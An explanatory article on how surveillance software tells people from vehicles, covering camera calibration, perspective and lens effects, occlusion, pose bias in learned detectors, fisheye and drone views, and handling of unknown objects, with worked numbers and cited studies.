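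The poles need to be far apart. Suppose the second pole is at 12 metres instead of 40, and the installer draws its bar 3 pixels too long. A person 1.8 metres tall will then measure about 1.4 metres at a distance of 40 metres. With the second pole at 40 metres, the same error gives 1.7 metres. Axis requires that the two bars not overlap in height, which rules out pairs as close together as the first.

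*Classifying Tracked Objects in Far-Field Video Surveillance* (Bose, 2004), a master's thesis at MIT, shows how much correcting for perspective can reduce classification errors. In one scene, a classifier that used only an object's size and speed got 9 per cent of people and vehicles wrong. After Bose corrected the perspective by hand, the error fell to 1.4 per cent. Giving the classifier each object's position in the uncorrected picture instead reduced the error to 0.5 per cent, because it could learn how size changes across the picture and where cars tend to drive.

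Calibration still depends on several assumptions, including flat ground. If a person stands on a loading platform 1 metre high, their feet appear higher in the picture, and the software places them farther away than they are. With the camera 4 metres up, the software overestimates the distance by a third and measures a 1.8-metre person as 2.4 metres tall. Collins and colleagues used a terrain map because large outdoor sites are seldom flat.

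The software also has to find the point where the object touches the ground. In VSAM's test, parked cars interfered with this even when they didn't hide the walker's feet. When the walker came close to two vehicles, the reflection in their bodywork shifted the bounding box away from the walker's feet, and the system underestimated the walker's position.

Calibration also assumes that each object is upright, and it gives no information about pose or heading. A correctly calibrated camera still measures an approaching car as 1.8 metres wide and a person lying on the ground as 0.3 metres high. Calibration does resolve the ambiguity at 55 degrees, where the car has the same aspect ratio as a person but is more than three times as wide.

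Some systems collect the reference sizes differently. Chen, Feris and colleagues (2008) let users set object sizes at different positions in the picture. Brown, Hampapur and colleagues (2006), in *Method and apparatus for object normalization using object classification*, a patent application from IBM, describe a way to do without the installer. A first classifier watches the scene for a long period and picks out tracks that it confidently labels as people. The software then fits a curved surface, a second-order polynomial with six coefficients, to their heights:

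height at (x, y) = a₁x² + a₂xy + a₃y² + a₄x + a₅y + a₆

A second surface does the same for the angle at which people lean in the picture. The method doesn't need flat ground, but the first classifier must already recognise some people from the new viewpoint. Brown and colleagues expect its most confident choices to be people with simple shapes and motions, without umbrellas or luggage, so the surface gives the expected size of an upright walker. The application gives no accuracy figures.

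### Leaning figures and bent lines

Brown and colleagues have to model the lean because upright people often don't look upright. When a camera tilts down, vertical lines converge towards the bottom of the picture, so people near the left and right edges appear to lean outwards. Lorex, which sells cameras for homes and small businesses, advises a tilt of 30 to 60 degrees in *Ensuring accurate person and vehicle detection*. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person halfway down the picture and 800 pixels from its centre appears to lean by about 25 degrees at a tilt of 30 degrees, and by about 39 degrees at a tilt of 45.

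The lean widens the box. For a figure h pixels tall and w wide that leans by an angle ρ,

aspect ratio = (h cos ρ + w sin ρ) / (w cos ρ + h sin ρ)

The person in the yard, 80 pixels high and 30 wide, has a height-to-width ratio of 2.7. A lean of 10 degrees lowers the ratio to 1.9, 20 degrees to 1.5 and 30 degrees to 1.3. At 45 degrees the box is square. The side view of the car, 160 pixels wide and 60 high, has a ratio of 0.4, which rises to 0.65 at 20 degrees.

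Camera roll, a rotation that tilts the horizon, makes everything lean by the same amount, so Axis requires a roll close to zero. Roll also makes calibration less accurate. If the camera in the example above rolls by 2 degrees, feet appear about 34 rows too low at one edge of a picture 1,920 pixels wide and about 34 rows too high at the other. For a person 1.8 metres tall and 40 metres away, the software then calculates a height of 1.35 metres at the first edge and 2.7 metres at the second, and VSAM's rule rejects the taller figure.

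*How to Diagnose a Camera Out of Use Case*, a support page from the camera supplier SCW, describes a rotated camera at a door. The software recognised people only when they came close, and by then the door they were opening blocked the view. It didn't seem to have this problem with vehicles on the same camera, which SCW puts down to their size.

Wide-angle lenses add barrel distortion, which bends straight lines most near the edges of the picture. In a common model, a point at distance r from the centre moves to r(1 − kr²), where k sets the strength. Suppose this pulls points near the edge inwards by 10 per cent. Small objects there shrink by 30 per cent along the line to the centre, but by only 10 per cent at right angles to it. At the left and right edges, that line is roughly horizontal, so the height-to-width ratio rises by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. A car with a ratio of 0.83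 would measure 1.07 there and count as a person. At the top and bottom edges, the ratio falls by the same factor.

Axis recommends using distortion correction on cameras that have it, and lists it as the fix when the software has trouble detecting objects at the edges of the image. Axis's perspective calibration isn't available on some panoramic cameras, although those have some of the widest views.

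### Half a van

Axis says partly hidden objects can cause false alarms. In its example, a small van coming out from behind a wall looks like a person because the visible part is tall and narrow.

Suppose a van 1.8 metres high drives into view at 3 metres per second, and the system processes ten frames a second. Each frame shows another 0.3 metres of the van, so its height-to-width ratio is 6 in the first frame, then 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2, and it reaches 1 in the sixth. If the software labels anything with a ratio above 1 a person and takes a vote over the first nine frames, "person" wins by five to three, with one tie. At 1 metre per second, the van looks like a person for about three times as long. At the original speed, the rule in metres labels the first three frames "human" and the next four "group" before it switches to "vehicle".

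Software can guard against errors from partial views by waiting until it has seen the whole object. Axis says it is particularly important for legs or wheels to be in view. Waiting delays the alarm, and a person who stays partly hidden behind a fence or a row of bins may never trigger it.

Hiding part of a person can make them look like a vehicle. If a wall hides all but the top 0.45 metres of someone whose shoulders are 0.5 metres wide, their height-to-width ratio is 0.9. The rule in metres still classifies them correctly, but only because of another error. The software treats the top of the wall as the ground, so it places the person about 1.5 times as far away as they are and measures their visible height as 0.67 metres. This passes the minimum height of 0.5 metres, which the true 0.45 metres would not.

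SCW's *Person Detection* shows software labelling a person as a vehicle when the camera looked down too steeply and saw only part of the body. SCW advises mounting the camera where it can see the whole body. At 63 degrees, the steepest view that Axis allows, a person has a ratio of 2.1 and an approaching car 2.6, so software that still works at that angle must use more than the ratio.

### Moving a classifier to another camera

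Researchers rarely publish separate scores for shape-based classifiers at different look-down angles. The closest substitute is to train a classifier on one camera and test it on another. Brown and colleagues list VSAM's system, which uses a separate network for each camera, among those that are "not view independent".

Bose used Stauffer and Grimson's tracker on video from ten outdoor scenes, chosen to represent the usual range of camera positions, directions and zoom. A typical person was only 10 by 25 pixels. To find out which measurements carry over between cameras, Bose scored each from 0 to 1 by how much information it gives about whether an object is a person or a vehicle. An object's size in pixels scored 0.71 within a single scene but 0.47 when Bose pooled seven scenes. The score for one measure of the silhouette's elongation fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Bose attributes drops like the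 one in elongation partly to camera elevation, which stretches objects more in one direction than the other, and partly to shadows. Bose counts aspect ratio among the measurements that don't carry over, and considers reliance on such measurements the main reason most classifiers fail in new scenes.

In the main test, a classifier learned from 30 labelled objects and then labelled 150 others. These are the average errors over five trials:

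| Training and testing | Measurements used | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Same scene | All | 0.3% |
| Same scene | Only those that carry over | 5.9% |
| Different scenes | All | 26% |
| Different scenes | Only those that carry over | 11.8% |
| Different scenes, then adapted to the new one | Those that carry over, then all | 5.6% |

With all the measurements, the classifier was almost perfect in the scene it was trained on but wrong about one object in four in a new scene. Leaving out size and similar measurements halved the errors in the new scene but increased them in the original one. For the last row, the classifier labelled objects in the new scene, then trained on its own labels and gave less weight to the uncertain ones, so people did not have to label any new objects. *Improving Object Classification in Far-Field Video* (Bose and Grimson, 2004) presents the same approach for urban and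 highway scenes.

The scenes differed in distance, zoom and shadows as well as angle, so the 26 per cent can't be attributed to angle alone. The test was also easier than a real site. Bose filmed in daylight and removed 194 tracks by hand because they showed groups, cyclists or serious tracking errors. The classifier still failed on some of the remaining objects, including partly hidden objects, objects with incomplete outlines and people merged with others.

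Shape-based classifiers can score well when the training and test objects come from the same collection of video. In *MultiClass Object Classification in Video Surveillance Systems*, Elhoseiny, Bakry and Elgammal (2013) sorted objects into five classes, including people, cars and bicycles. They compared a classifier that used the directions of edges inside each object with others that used mainly geometric measurements, such as aspect ratio and compactness. The edge-based classifier was right 71.4 per cent of the time and the best geometric one 95.1 per cent, a gap they attribute to the objects' low resolution. They trained on 80 per cent of the samples and tested on the rest, without separating the results by camera or angle. They also left out any object whose box overlapped others by 10 per cent or more, so the score is weak evidence of how well the method works in crowded scenes.

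## What learned detectors fixed and what they kept

The rules and classifiers described so far use only the blob, so a shadow attached to a person or a car door missing from the blob changes their measurements. A learned detector processes the whole picture and proposes its own boxes, which removes several of the earlier errors. It still depends on its training images, most of which show upright people from about head height.

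Axis' *AI in video analytics* (2021) distinguishes three ways to build software that recognises objects. In traditional programming, a developer chooses the features to look for, such as edges and corners, and decides how to combine them. In what Axis calls classical machine learning, the developer still designs the features, but training determines how to combine them. VSAM's network, with its four hand-picked measurements, is an early example. In deep learning, training produces both the features and their combinations.

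### From picture to scored boxes

Duan, Tezcan and colleagues (2020), in *RAPiD*, published the formulas of a detector for ceiling cameras. Apart from one extra output, an angle for each box, it follows YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. It works like this:

1. The backbone, a network with many layers of small filters, turns the picture into three grids of numbers. Training sets the filters' values. The finest grid has one cell for every 8 by 8 pixels, the coarsest one for every 32 by 32.
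2. A second network passes information between the grids, so that the fine grid can report small objects and the coarse grid large ones.
3. A detection head computes three candidate boxes for every cell, each with a confidence score.
4. The software drops boxes whose confidence is below a threshold, 0.3 in Duan and colleagues' tests. Where several of the remaining boxes overlap strongly, it keeps the one with the highest score.

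A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 21,504 cells and therefore 64,512 candidate boxes, nearly all of which the last step throws away.

The head's raw outputs, written t below, become a box as follows. The cell is in column j, each cell is s pixels wide, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

horizontal centre = s × (j + σ(t₁))

width = preset width × e^t₂

height = preset height × e^t₃

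confidence = σ(t₄)

Suppose the cell is in column 50 of the finest grid, the preset box is 30 pixels wide and 80 high, and the four outputs are 0, 0, 0.1 and 2. The predicted box is then centred 404 pixels from the left edge, 30 pixels wide and 88 high, with a confidence of 0.88.

The detector examines each frame separately, so a person who stops walking doesn't fade into the background. It also doesn't need a clean outline. People drew the boxes in the training images around bodies and left the shadows out, so the detector learns to do the same. In the factory yard, the long shadow that caused a person to be labelled a vehicle would ideally fall outside the box. A car whose grey doors match the road still has wheels, lights and windows that the detector can use.

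Duan and colleagues list hard shadows and low light among the conditions that still cause trouble, and their detector also reported people who appeared only on a projection screen. The last step, which removes duplicate boxes, can also delete a real person. If two people stand one behind the other and their boxes are the same size, 30 pixels wide and offset sideways by 8 pixels, the boxes share 58 per cent of their combined area. Software that treats any overlap above 50 per cent as a duplicate will report one person.

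A product can also require motion even when its detector doesn't need it. Axis applies its two-second movement requirement to deep-learning cameras too, and warns that the software takes longer to detect someone walking straight towards the camera than someone crossing the view.

### The upright box from 2005 to 2026

In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*. Their method was for years the standard way to find people in single pictures. It slid a window 64 pixels wide and 128 high across the picture at many scales. At each position it summarised the directions of the edges in 3,780 numbers, and a classifier turned these into a score. The method didn't need motion or a blob, but its window was shaped for a standing person, who filled about 96 pixels of the height. The same person lying across the view would be 96 pixels long and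 wouldn't fit in the 64-pixel width.

The Caltech pedestrian benchmark, which Piotr Dollár and colleagues introduced in 2009 with video from a moving car, scored detectors against boxes of a fixed shape. Because a walker's box widens and narrows with every step, the benchmark replaced the width of each labelled box with 0.41 times its height, a height-to-width ratio of about 2.4. This is sensible for people walking on a pavement, but it would give a person lying across the view, 1.75 metres long and 0.3 metres high, a box 12 centimetres wide.

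Faster R-CNN, a 2015 detector by Shaoqing Ren, Kaiming He and colleagues, replaced the single window with preset boxes called anchors. It used nine at each position, with square, tall and wide versions in each of three sizes. During training, a preset counted as a match for an object if the two shared at least 70 per cent of their combined area, or if no other preset fitted that object better. A wide preset could match someone lying down, but when Liliang Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to pedestrians in 2016, they gave every preset the Caltech shape. A preset 33 pixels wide and 80 high shares only 26 per cent of its combined area with a lying person 80 wide and 33 high. As a result, training includes many good matches for people walking but hardly any for people lying down.

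Many current detectors have no preset box shapes. In YOLO11 and the newer YOLO26, each cell predicts the distances from a point in the cell to the four sides of the box. YOLO26 also learns to output one box per object, so it can skip the step that deletes duplicates. RT-DETRv2 refines a few hundred candidate boxes in several rounds, also without preset shapes. The experiments below use all three. Their formulas no longer favour upright people, but the detectors may still learn that preference from their training images.

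### Regularities nobody wrote down

Robert Geirhos and colleagues named the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* in 2020. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in familiar conditions but is not what makes the object a person or a vehicle. The usual example is a network that recognises cows by the grass they stand on and fails when a cow is on a beach. Training reinforces any feature that lowers the error on the training images, so it does not favour the cow over the grass if both predict the label.

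Posture is a likely weak point in detecting people. Most of the detectors in this section start from *COCO*, a large collection of everyday photographs, and *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) cites an estimate that about 85 per cent of the people in it are upright. A detector that found 95 per cent of the upright people and half of the others would still find 88 per cent overall, and that average alone would give little reason to suspect a problem.

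Street detectors seem to rely on legs. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared how often several pedestrian detectors trained on city scenes missed people with different parts of the body hidden. Miss rates differed by an average of 21.1 percentage points when lower-body joints were hidden, against 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. The detectors also missed people more often when their legs were together or when they were side-on to the camera. VSAM's dispersedness measure also used spread legs to tell a person from a car, but no programmer chose that cue for the street detectors. The evidence is indirect, because a person whose legs are hidden is often standing behind a car, which changes the rest of the picture too.

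A network can also learn details of the place where its training images were recorded. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) trained a small network to find people in heat-camera images from drones. It found 32.7 per cent of them when the test images came from the same recordings as the training images, and 12.3 per cent when they came from separate recordings. They call the comparison exploratory, partly because they had tuned one component on images that later served as test data.

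The selection of training images can even bring back the effect of a shape rule. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) examines images that a robotics company collects on solar construction sites. Software finds the workers, estimates the position of their joints and discards uncertain estimates. Workers who were kneeling, squatting or bent double made up only 2 per cent of what was left. The filter was apparently part of the reason. In four checks, it kept such workers between a quarter and two thirds as often as others, and the lowest figure came from the check that used the shape of the box. In one pair of examples, the standing worker's box was 2.7 times as high as it was wide and the kneeling worker's 1.7 times. Nobody had set a limit on this ratio, but the filter removed many of the same people that a limit would have. Agarwal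 and colleagues have not checked the discarded images by hand, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Objects in unusual poses

In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested image-recognition networks on rotated three-dimensional models of familiar objects, such as a school bus. The networks recognised the objects in their usual positions but misclassified them in 97 per cent of all possible poses.

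That test did not include human viewers, but *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) did. It used 147 pictures of 51 objects, upright and turned, with no background. The viewer chose between two names for each object, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The human participants either had unlimited time or saw the picture for a fraction of a second before a flickering pattern replaced it.

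| Viewer | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 0.04 seconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-recognition networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The last three are vision-language models, which take in both images and text. GPT-4o closed a little over half of the gap between the networks' average and people with unlimited time, and Gemini 1.5 Flash closed nearly all of it. Those models date from 2024 and have had several successors, so the best current ones can probably do better than the table shows.

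The networks' score also needs some correction, because Ollikka and colleagues had picked 45 of the 96 turned pictures for the reason that another network, EfficientNet, failed on them. On the other 51, the five networks averaged 80 per cent, still well below people's nearly perfect score. The networks did well on the same objects turned by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain their errors.

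All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, which Ollikka and colleagues attribute to the stretcher's thin legs. The networks seem to have relied on details rather than overall structure, whereas the old shape rules used only the outline.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested whether vision-language models can judge how an object has turned between two pictures. Nine open models were right 84.2 per cent of the time on average about whether the object had turned, but only 37.1 per cent of the time about how the turn compared with 90 degrees. Guessing gives 33.3 per cent on the second question, and people reach 93.3. Commercial models scored higher but followed the same pattern. These results don't contradict Gemini's, because a model can name an object without judging its angle.

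*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared image models at viewpoints missing from their reference pictures. DINOv3 did best overall, but at the most extreme viewpoints it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands, thin objects with little surface to recognise.

### People who kneel, crouch or lie down

Agarwal and colleagues tested YOLO11 in conditions closer to a security camera's than the turned school bus was. They rendered 200 simulated construction scenes with upright workers, then again with the same workers kneeling, bending and in other poses from the researchers' collection. The camera, lighting and positions stayed the same. The detector's recall, the share of people it finds, was about 17 percentage points lower with the varied poses.

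A kneeling person is also smaller in the picture, so the team repeated the test with the standing figures shrunk to the same height. In a subset of 130 people who weren't crowded or cut off by the picture's edge, the gap was 29 points at the original sizes and 18 after the shrinking. Size therefore explains part of the loss, and posture, which changes the person's outline, explains much of the rest. The simulation has limits. Swapping one set of computer-generated standing workers for another changed recall by as much as the poses did, and the team had adapted the detector with only 200 real photographs.

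Suitable training can apparently close most of this gap. *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026) used a small YOLO11 model adapted to indoor scenes with people lying or sitting on the floor. The model detected 96 per cent of the people in abnormal poses and 98 per cent in normal ones. Its precision, the share of detections that are correct, was 86 per cent for abnormal poses and 95 per cent for normal ones. The test set was small, with 360 people in 237 indoor pictures.

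*TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (2026) tested the effect of training data on detectors for rescue robots, which work from laser scans and sometimes camera images as well. Retraining the detectors without any examples of people lying down lowered most of their overall scores only modestly, but scores for people lying down collapsed almost completely, whatever the detector's design.

### The view from the ceiling

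Ceiling cameras often have a fisheye lens, which covers a whole room in one round picture. A standing person appears along a line from the centre to the edge, so people on opposite sides of the room point in opposite directions. Detectors that draw upright boxes usually miss people who don't appear upright. An earlier method rotated the picture in steps of 15 degrees and ran YOLO each time on the part where people appear upright, which took 24 runs per picture.

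RAPiD predicts an angle for each box and needs only one run per image. Duan and colleagues measured the angle's effect in average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A version without the learned angle scored 81.2 after training on ordinary photographs, including rotated copies. Extra training on ceiling images raised the score by 4.7 points to 85.9, a larger gain than the learned angle, which added 3.0 points to reach 88.9.

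Those results came from staged recordings. Tezcan, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *WEPDTOF*, pointed out that people in the existing test videos moved in set patterns, and that one collection, CEPDOF, contained 17 people in a single room. They assembled 14 YouTube videos showing 188 people in places such as shops, offices and a kindergarten. Wakai, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Panoramic Distortion-Aware Tokenization for Person Detection and Localization in Overhead Fisheye Images*, retrained several detectors and compared them on CEPDOF, WEPDTOF and a third collection, LOAF, which separates people by distance. The LOAF scores use a stricter standard for overlap, so they aren't comparable with those in the first two columns.

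| Detector | CEPDOF, staged | WEPDTOF, real | LOAF, within 10 m | LOAF, beyond 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPiD | 78.6 | 54.0 | 54.8 | 7.9 |
| Yang and colleagues' detector, 2023 | 78.3 | 45.3 | 66.1 | 12.6 |
| Wakai and colleagues' detector | 85.6 | 74.9 | 62.8 | 44.6 |

RAPiD lost 25 points on the real footage, while Wakai and colleagues' detector lost 11. Their detector first unrolls the round picture into a panorama, in which everyone stands upright, and is designed to preserve the signals from small figures. Unrolling alone, which restores the usual view of people, raised its score on LOAF from 40.2 to 49.8. Even so, the detector found only 69 per cent of the people in the real footage.

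Experiments with YOLO26 show how closely a detector can fit the setting it was trained on. In *PMOF*, Wermuth, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) filmed passengers in a small rail vehicle from a fisheye camera 1.5 metres up, well below the usual 2.5 to 4 metres. They trained YOLO26 on different sets of images and tested it in the cabin and in offices.

| Training images | Score in the cabin | Score in offices |
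|---|---|---|
| Offices | 74.5 | 90.9 |
| Cabin | 89.9 | 60.1 |
| Both | 93.6 | 93.1 |
| Both, plus altered copies | 94.8 | 96.5 |

The software made the altered copies by rotating, rescaling or flipping pictures, or by changing their brightness. The model trained only on pictures of the cabin found 21.6 per cent of the people in the offices, although 98.6 per cent of its detections were correct. Guards in a building would rarely notice this failure, because they would get few false alarms and no alert about the people the model missed.

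With both sets of images, the gap between the two settings nearly disappeared. The scores are somewhat inflated, though, because Wermuth and colleagues saved the model at several points in training and reported whichever version did best on each test set. The cabin test also had only five recordings.

SCW acknowledges this limit in its own product. Its person detector, made by NVIDIA, learned from images of people facing the camera, facing away, sideways and at an angle between. It had no training on views from directly above, and SCW advises against using it that way, for example over a doorway. The company says the detector looks for the shape "you would expect to see on a bathroom sign". SCW expects a camera with a fixed wide-angle lens to be much less accurate at a mounting height of 2.4 to 2.7 metres and to make almost no detections above 4.6 metres. The factory yard camera, at 4 metres,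 is between those heights.

### The view from the air

People in drone images are very small and seen from steep angles. According to the survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), one leading detector of its time scored 50 per cent lower on the VisDrone collection of drone images than on ground-level photographs.

*FlyPose* (Farooq, Brenner and Stütz, 2026) followed one detector, RT-DETRv2, through several rounds of training. The scores are average precision at the stricter standard. FlyPose-104 is the paper's own set of 104 difficult aerial pictures, some taken from directly above.

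| Training images | Ground photographs | VisDrone | FlyPose-104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground photographs | 60.8 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| Then VisDrone | 21.3 | 21.1 | 22.4 |
| Then eight more aerial collections | 22.2 | 21.1 | 22.7 |
| Then ground photographs again | 61.4 | 20.2 | 25.1 |

Training on aerial pictures doubled the detector's score on them but cut its score on ground photographs by two thirds. Adding ground photographs back into the training restored the score on those pictures, with almost no loss on aerial ones. A detector adapted to one steep camera view could get worse at ordinary views in the same way. The nearly 67,000 extra aerial training images in the third round hardly changed the score on VisDrone, but they greatly improved the score on thermal images, which the detector had barely seen before.

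Vision-language models have the same weakness to a smaller degree. *CrossVL* (2026) tested Microsoft's Florence-2 on ground and aerial pictures and found that it scored 8.6 points lower on the aerial ones. New training methods narrowed the gap to 6.7 points and raised the aerial score from 58.7 to 61.0. One of those methods, used alone, widened the gap to 12.6 points because it improved only the ground score.

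### Would more varied images solve it?

Much of the evidence supports the view that the detectors lack the right examples and that more varied training images will fix the problem. Scores for lying people, vehicle cabins and heat-camera images all went from poor to good once the training included them. Axis also drops the upright-pose condition for its deep-learning cameras, which is consistent with this view.

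The manual isn't quite consistent about this, since its general list of conditions says people should be upright and doesn't exempt any camera. Its warning about views from above also covers both kinds of camera. Axis doesn't promise that deep learning works from every angle, and its white paper says a detector can handle rotation if it was trained for that.

Varied images don't help when a person covers too few pixels. Many detectors shrink the picture before they process it. If a picture 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to 640, a person at Axis's minimum height of 43 pixels shrinks to 14, less than two cells of a detector's finest grid. Running the detector on tiles of the full-resolution picture avoids this loss but takes several runs per frame. Venkat and Anjali tested YOLO11n, the smallest YOLO11 model, on drone video 3,840 pixels wide and needed 24 runs to cover each frame at full resolution.

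The computer inside a camera limits how much of that work is possible. Axis describes two kinds of chip. One speeds up particular classical algorithms for a few types of object, such as people and vehicles, and uses very little power. The other runs deep-learning models in general. The upright-person condition is partly due to hardware, so owners of the older cameras can't remove it by collecting better images. They would have to buy new cameras or analyse the video on a server. Axis also argues that a classical algorithm can do about as well as deep learning on a narrow, well-specified task, with less computation and much less training data. That is a reasonable claim for a level view of a gate.

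Learned detectors still trade accuracy for speed. Moving from the smaller to the larger of two picture sizes raised RAPiD's score on CEPDOF from 82.4 to 85.8, but cut its speed on a modest graphics card from 7.0 to 3.7 frames per second. Farooq and colleagues chose a small backbone so their detector would run on a drone in 13 milliseconds per picture, and accepted that it would miss tiny people in the background. The vision-language models that did best on turned objects are far larger than these detectors, and Ollikka and colleagues used them over the internet.

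Rare combinations of pose, camera angle and lighting are the hardest to cover. Suppose a company labels 10,000 people and 2 per cent of them are kneeling or bent double, as in Agarwal and colleagues' collection. That gives 200 examples. If a tenth of those come from cameras pointing steeply down, and a tenth of that group were filmed at night, only 2 remain. Ten times as much footage would yield 20, provided no quality filter removed them. Simulated people could fill such gaps more cheaply, but Agarwal and colleagues haven't yet tested whether training on them improves detection in real footage.

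Venkat and Anjali's field test shows how badly a current detector can do on a rare combination of conditions. They filmed from a drone with the camera pointing down, at a site absent from all training data. A walking person filmed from 117 metres was among YOLO11n's 16 strongest detections in up to 92 per cent of frames. A person keeping still in earth-coloured clothes, filmed on another day from heights of 30 to 117 metres, was among them in only 0 to 7.5 per cent. The detector judges each frame separately, so the lack of movement can't be the direct cause. Posture and the lack of contrast with the ground are more likely causes, though the test can't separate their effects.

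The confidence threshold doesn't carry over to new places either. In a separate test on photographs from mountain searches, Venkat and Anjali set YOLO11n's threshold at one location to allow a fixed number of false detections per picture, then used the same threshold at other locations. The detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false detections there as intended. An installer who copies settings between sites would have the same problem, and would have to raise the threshold at the new site and miss some real people as a result.

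## Objects the system has no category for

Surveillance cameras also record things that are neither people nor vehicles. Most detectors can only output labels from a list fixed before training, and many use COCO's 80 categories. These include ten animals, among them elephants, zebras and giraffes, but no deer or foxes. They also include bicycles and motorcycles, but no wheelchairs, e-scooters or delivery robots. An object that fits none of a system's categories is called unknown. If a deer walks through the factory yard, an ordinary detector either mislabels it or reports nothing.

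### Scores that must add up to one

Many classifiers turn their raw outputs into scores with a function called softmax. If the raw outputs for N labels are z₁ to z_N, the score for label i is

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + … + e^z_N)

The scores always add up to one over the labels on the list. They depend only on the differences between the raw outputs, so adding the same number to every output leaves them unchanged. The next table uses invented outputs from a classifier whose only labels are "person" and "vehicle". The last column shows an alternative, the independent score 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is the raw output for "person".

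| Object | Raw output, person | Raw output, vehicle | Softmax score, person | Independent score, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | −2 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Deer | −2 | −5 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Tarpaulin in the wind | −4 | −4 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The deer matches neither label well, but it matches "vehicle" even less than "person", so softmax gives it 0.95 for "person". The score means only that the object is more like a person than a vehicle. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) pointed out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that softmax, by construction, cannot output "none of the known classes".

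Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, proposed the first test protocol for detectors that face unknown objects. In their opening example, a Faster R-CNN detector trained on 20 categories that did not include elephants labelled an elephant a cow with a score of 0.96.

Faster R-CNN already had an extra "background" label for regions without an object of interest. In the deer example, a raw background output of 0 would lower the softmax score for "person" to 0.12, while an output of −4 would leave it at 0.84. Training adjusts this output for the grass, walls and sky in the training pictures, but it doesn't guarantee a suitable output for an animal that never appeared in them. Dhamija and colleagues argue that the number of possible unknown objects is infinite, so no training set can contain examples of them all.

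A detector that scores each category independently can reject an unknown object by giving every category a low score, but only if its raw output for "person" is low when the camera sees a deer. RetinaNet, which scores categories this way, labelled one of the unknown objects in the same paper a cow with a score of 0.77. Early YOLO detectors added a separate score for whether a box contained any known object, but that score was also high for many unknown objects.

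Adding categories to a classifier can make a wrong label harmless. If the classifier also has a "cow" category, and its raw output for "cow" is 1 when it processes the deer image, the softmax scores are 0.95 for "cow" and 0.05 for "person", so a rule that covers only people doesn't apply. Dhamija and colleagues likewise suggest that including categories a user doesn't care about helps keep other objects out of the categories the user does care about.

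### What a reject threshold costs

The simplest way to reject unknown objects is to discard every detection whose score is below a threshold. VSAM's network did this and still let about a third of the clutter through. Some real people also get low scores, so a threshold can discard them too.

Suppose that 40 people and 200 deer cross the yard in one month. The detector's raw outputs for "person" follow bell curves with a mean of 3 for people and 0 for deer, each with a standard deviation of 1.5. The software converts these outputs to independent scores.

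| Threshold | People reported | People missed | Deer reported as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 34 | 6 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 12 | 14 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes 86 false alarms but makes the detector miss 11 more people. No threshold brings both false alarms and missed people close to zero, because the scores for people and deer overlap. Only a detector that separates people from deer better could do that.

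Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, measured this trade-off on a detector that reports rejected objects as "unknown" if they look like objects at all. As they raised the threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, accuracy on known objects fell and the detector found a larger share of unknown objects. They chose 0.25, which gave the highest sum of the two measures after dividing each by its maximum. This sum weights both measures equally, so a security company that cared more about missing a person than failing to flag a deer would have reason to choose a lower value.

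### Wrong label, no report or an "unknown" flag

A system can mislabel an unfamiliar object, fail to report it or flag it as unknown. For an intruder alarm, failing to report it is usually the worst outcome, because the "object" may include a person. If a detector misses someone on an e-scooter or in a wheelchair, it raises no alarm and nobody finds out. A wrong label can be just as bad if the software calls that person a vehicle and the rule covers only people. If it calls a deer a person, it raises a false alarm, which a guard can dismiss. An "unknown" flag also takes up a guard's time, but it lets them check the object.

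A vehicle count will be too low if the software misses a new kind of electric cargo tricycle, and too high if it labels a delivery robot a car. These errors can cancel out over a day, so a plausible total doesn't show that the labels were right. If the software only flags an object as "unknown", somebody still has to decide whether it was a vehicle. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) therefore treats unknown members of a known group, such as vehicles or animals, as a separate problem. A detector that could report "vehicle, type unknown" would let the software count the tricycle correctly. *NEST* (2026) notes that few detectors give broader labels like this, such as "animal" for a zebra.

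Whether a detector misses an unknown object or mislabels it depends partly on what the object looks like. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, sorted unknown objects by their similarity to the categories a detector had learned. For a detector trained to recognize cats, dogs and horses, the similar objects included foxes and zebras. Detectors located similar objects more easily than dissimilar ones, but also mistook them for known objects more often.

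The second problem is easy to overlook in a test. In an older benchmark that Montoya and colleagues examined, a Faster R-CNN trained on driving video detected nothing in 59 per cent of the pictures from one collection. The benchmark's usual scores were based only on the boxes a detector drew, so these pictures did not affect the result.

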